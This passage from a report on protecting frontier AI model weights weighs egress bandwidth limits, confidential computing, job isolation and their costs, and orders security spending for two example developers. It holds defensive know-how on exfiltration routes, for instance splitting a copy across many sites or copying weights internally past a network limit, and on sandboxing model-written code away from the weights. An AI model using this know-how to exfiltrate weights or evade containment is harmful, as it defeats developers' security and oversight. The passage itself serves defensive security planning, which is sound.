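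| Limit on outgoing data | Full 2 TB copy | 500 GB four-bit copy | 200 GB effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10 Mb/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 1.9 days |
| 1 Mb/s | 185 days | 46 days | 18.5 days |

The limit protects the weights only if somebody notices the theft before it finishes. At 1 Mb/s, copying the 200 GB takes longer than Mandiant's median discovery time of 14 days, but much less than its 122-day median for espionage. Making the copy take 122 days would require a limit of about 0.15 Mb/s.

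RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about such limits. Some thought the limits would be incredibly useful for preventing theft and would barely restrict legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

The two camps may have had different systems in mind. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so 1,000 people or agents who each receive 30 tokens a second need about 0.96 Mb/s. A limit of 1 Mb/s could therefore be enough for internal text use of a model. A public service with a million simultaneous conversations would need almost 1 Gb/s, and a thief could send out a full copy of the weights over that link in an afternoon. Research on a model's internals also needs far more bandwidth than text does. In the earlier example, a complete record of the model's activity during one 1,000-token answer was 1.2 GB, which would take two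 hours and 40 minutes to send at 1 Mb/s.

A developer can keep the limit low by moving work that produces a lot of data into the zone. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the zone and sending out combined results instead of raw ones. They warn that the approach assumes the model is much larger than its necessary outputs, and they don't specify thresholds. A 100 GB model would fit through a 1 Mb/s link in just over nine days, so a move to smaller models would weaken this control.

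Keeping copies of a model at many sites also weakens this protection. If 100 sites each hold the model behind a 10 Mb/s limit, a thief who controls all of them can take a different hundredth of it from each site and have the whole model in 4.4 hours. Unreleased models need to run in fewer places, so they are easier to protect this way than models that serve customers worldwide.

Where the limit is placed matters as much as the rate it allows. If it covers only the cluster's internet link, a thief can still copy the weights from a training job to an ordinary experiment in 40 seconds and look for another way to get them out from there. A limit around the weight tier also slows that internal copy. Even a hardware limit doesn't stop someone with physical access from removing a drive.

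Anthropic has used egress limits since 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the first version of these limits preliminary and more experimental than the company's other new measures. Anthropic wants to set the limits low enough that even an attacker who has otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. Its security systems can also block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual.

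Anthropic reports that setting the limits improved its detection and response, because staff had to find out which data was leaving its internal systems and why. This benefit doesn't depend on the limits stopping a thief. The company also sees the limits as preparation for possibly moving weights to disconnected networks. The 2025 descriptions give no speeds, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table comes closest. The descriptions do show that one frontier developer found the burden low enough to start.

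### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data while a program uses it. In the form that would help most with weights, the accelerator holds a secret key that its host machine cannot read. The accelerator must prove its identity and show that it is running approved firmware before a key service releases the weights. The weights then pass through the host encrypted. The accelerator closes its memory to the host, decrypts the weights and computes with them. It re-encrypts anything sensitive before the host regains access.

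An attacker who controls the host's operating system would then find only encrypted weights in its memory and on its disks. A sandbox can't offer that protection once an attacker has broken out of it. In 2024, OpenAI described a further use, in which the developer encrypts weights for a particular group of accelerators. A thief who copied the checkpoint store couldn't decrypt the weights on any other machine.

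Confidential computing doesn't protect the weights from programs that have permission to use them. If a job inside the accelerator can read the model and write out results, a malicious version of that job can try to write out the model. Confidential computing therefore complements job isolation. It keeps the host out, while storage permissions and signed code determine which jobs get the weights.

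Current accelerators still fall short of the SL5 draft. Blackwell relies on the host's main processor to check code and protect memory, so a flaw in that processor could expose the accelerator too. The draft calls for the accelerator to do both by itself and to encrypt its links to other accelerators. Current accelerators also lack the physical protection and a defence against composition attacks.

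Money alone cannot close these gaps quickly, because chip makers have to design the security features into the silicon, which takes years, and buyers have little influence once a design is final. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time, and whether checks on the sequence of operations can work for training and interpretability research.

The value of confidential computing was one of only two points of "overwhelming agreement" among the experts RAND interviewed, although RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology was not yet ready for production. A developer that wants to stop criminal groups does not have to wait for hardware that meets SL5, because a group that has taken over a host remotely usually can't open the server and probe its chips. Current hardware's lack of physical protection therefore matters less against such a group than against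 a state.

### What isolation costs

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is the best public evidence of how much isolation burdens a frontier developer, though it doesn't include a dollar figure. OpenAI reported that raising the security of its research environments took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code. Staff then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume, and some needed further changes first.

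More pauses followed in August. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Safety and alignment work moved to the new environments first, so other research waited longer.

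Isolation accounts for only part of the two-week pause, since OpenAI used the time to strengthen its own defences, attack them and expand its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Part of the delay probably came from hurriedly adding the boundaries to a cluster already full of work. A developer that starts earlier can move one group of jobs at a time while the rest keep running.

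OpenAI's account gives no performance figures for its sandboxes or network controls. Its only figure is for monitoring, which takes roughly 20 percent of the inference computing that it watches, though the share varies a lot between workloads. A developer can measure the slowdown from its own isolation by running the same job with and without the boundary. On a cluster of 20,000 accelerators, a 3 percent slowdown would waste the equivalent of 600 accelerators. The main burden of fabric partitions is probably configuration work rather than lost speed, because the network adapters check the partition keys themselves.

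Idle machines can cost more than the engineers who build the boundary. If separating jobs leaves an average of 1,000 accelerators unused, and each is worth $2 an hour, the idle time costs about $17.5 million a year. Ten engineers at $500,000 each would cost $5 million. A scheduler that can clean machines and move them between tiers quickly may therefore save more than it costs to build.

Researchers' lost time is harder to estimate. If isolation takes 20 minutes a day from each of 300 researchers, the company loses 100 working hours a day, equivalent to about 12 full-time researchers. The loss is smaller when the boundary fits the way people already work, because removing access to the weights doesn't slow an experiment that never needed them.

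Anthropic reported in 2025 that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or closely related roles, against an expected need of 5 to 10 percent. Job isolation could account for only part of that figure, which covers all of Anthropic's security work. The company also required signed changes and extra reviews for its most sensitive code, and says this did not significantly slow its engineers, partly because Claude helped review routine changes. This is the company's own assessment, but it suggests that signing code for a weight tier need not be severely disruptive.

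A developer that weighs only its own costs and losses will probably spend too little. Nevo, the RAND study's first author, argues in the policy proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises their AI systems, and that a company that invests heavily in security when its competitors don't will fall behind them. Regulators and customers should therefore not assume that what a developer chooses to spend is right for everyone else.

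### An order of spending for two developers

As an illustration, suppose two developers each have five engineers for a year, or 60 engineer-months. Developer A has a flat cluster where 300 researchers can read the checkpoints, which are stored in 12 places. Developer B has already confined its weights to three places in a separate tier, and 20 people can read them.

| Step | Developer A | Months | Developer B | Months |
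|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove experiments' access to the weights | 4 | Isolate the management plane and protect administrators' credentials | 16 |
| 2 | Cut the copies from 12 places to three | 6 | Lower the egress limit and enforce it in hardware | 12 |
| 3 | Limit outgoing data and allow only approved addresses | 8 | Separate machines that run model-written code from those that hold weights | 12 |
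| 4 | Put model-written code in sandboxes, away from the weights | 12 | Require signed code in the weight tier | 12 |
| 5 | Isolate the management plane | 14 | Split the weight tier by model | 6 |
| 6 | Give jobs with weights their own machines and fabric partition | 16 | Try confidential computing on a few machines | 2 |

Developer A spends 32 of its 60 months on job isolation, in steps 1, 4 and 6. Step 1 achieves by far the most per month of work, because it cuts the number of accounts that can open the weights from 300 to 20 in four months. If A had started with fabric partitions, it would have spent 16 months and all 300 accounts could still have read the weights through storage.

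The egress limit comes early for A because the later steps take most of the year. If A's cluster has a 100 Gb/s link to the internet, a full copy of the weights can leave in under three minutes. A limit of 1 Gb/s raises that to 4.4 hours, which at least gives staff time to respond to an alert while the later steps continue.

Developer B spends only 18 months on job isolation, in steps 3 and 5. Its experiments already have no ordinary route to the weights, so a skilled intruder will look for an administrator's credential instead. B gains more by protecting those credentials and by installing a limit that no one holding them can change. Signed code then makes its weight tier close to the enclave in the SL5 draft.

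RAND advises developers to make sure the controls at one security level work properly before paying for the next, since costs rise steeply. It makes an exception for measures that take years to prepare. For A, this means postponing the enclave but telling chip suppliers now which security features its next accelerators should have.

### What would change the order

Developer A might have reason to do the last step first if the test from an ordinary job shows that the file servers trust their clients or that an experiment can read a training job's memory over the fabric.

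If there were signs that an intruder was already inside, restricting outgoing traffic would come first, because the developer can block unapproved addresses within hours, whereas finding every copy of the weights could take weeks. Replacing the exposed credentials would come next.

Developer B should return to job isolation if its red team keeps crossing into the weight tier without an administrator's credential, or if B starts letting evaluators run their own code on the cluster. If B plans to serve the protected model to millions of customers, its second step should change, because serving them would require too much traffic for a low limit. B would then do better to put those months into signed code and reducing the number of sites that hold the model.

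If either developer is mainly worried about an employee who uses the weights every day, most of the table's priorities are wrong for that developer. Restricted interfaces and a second person's approval should come before further partitions, because the existing partitions already let that employee's jobs reach the weights.
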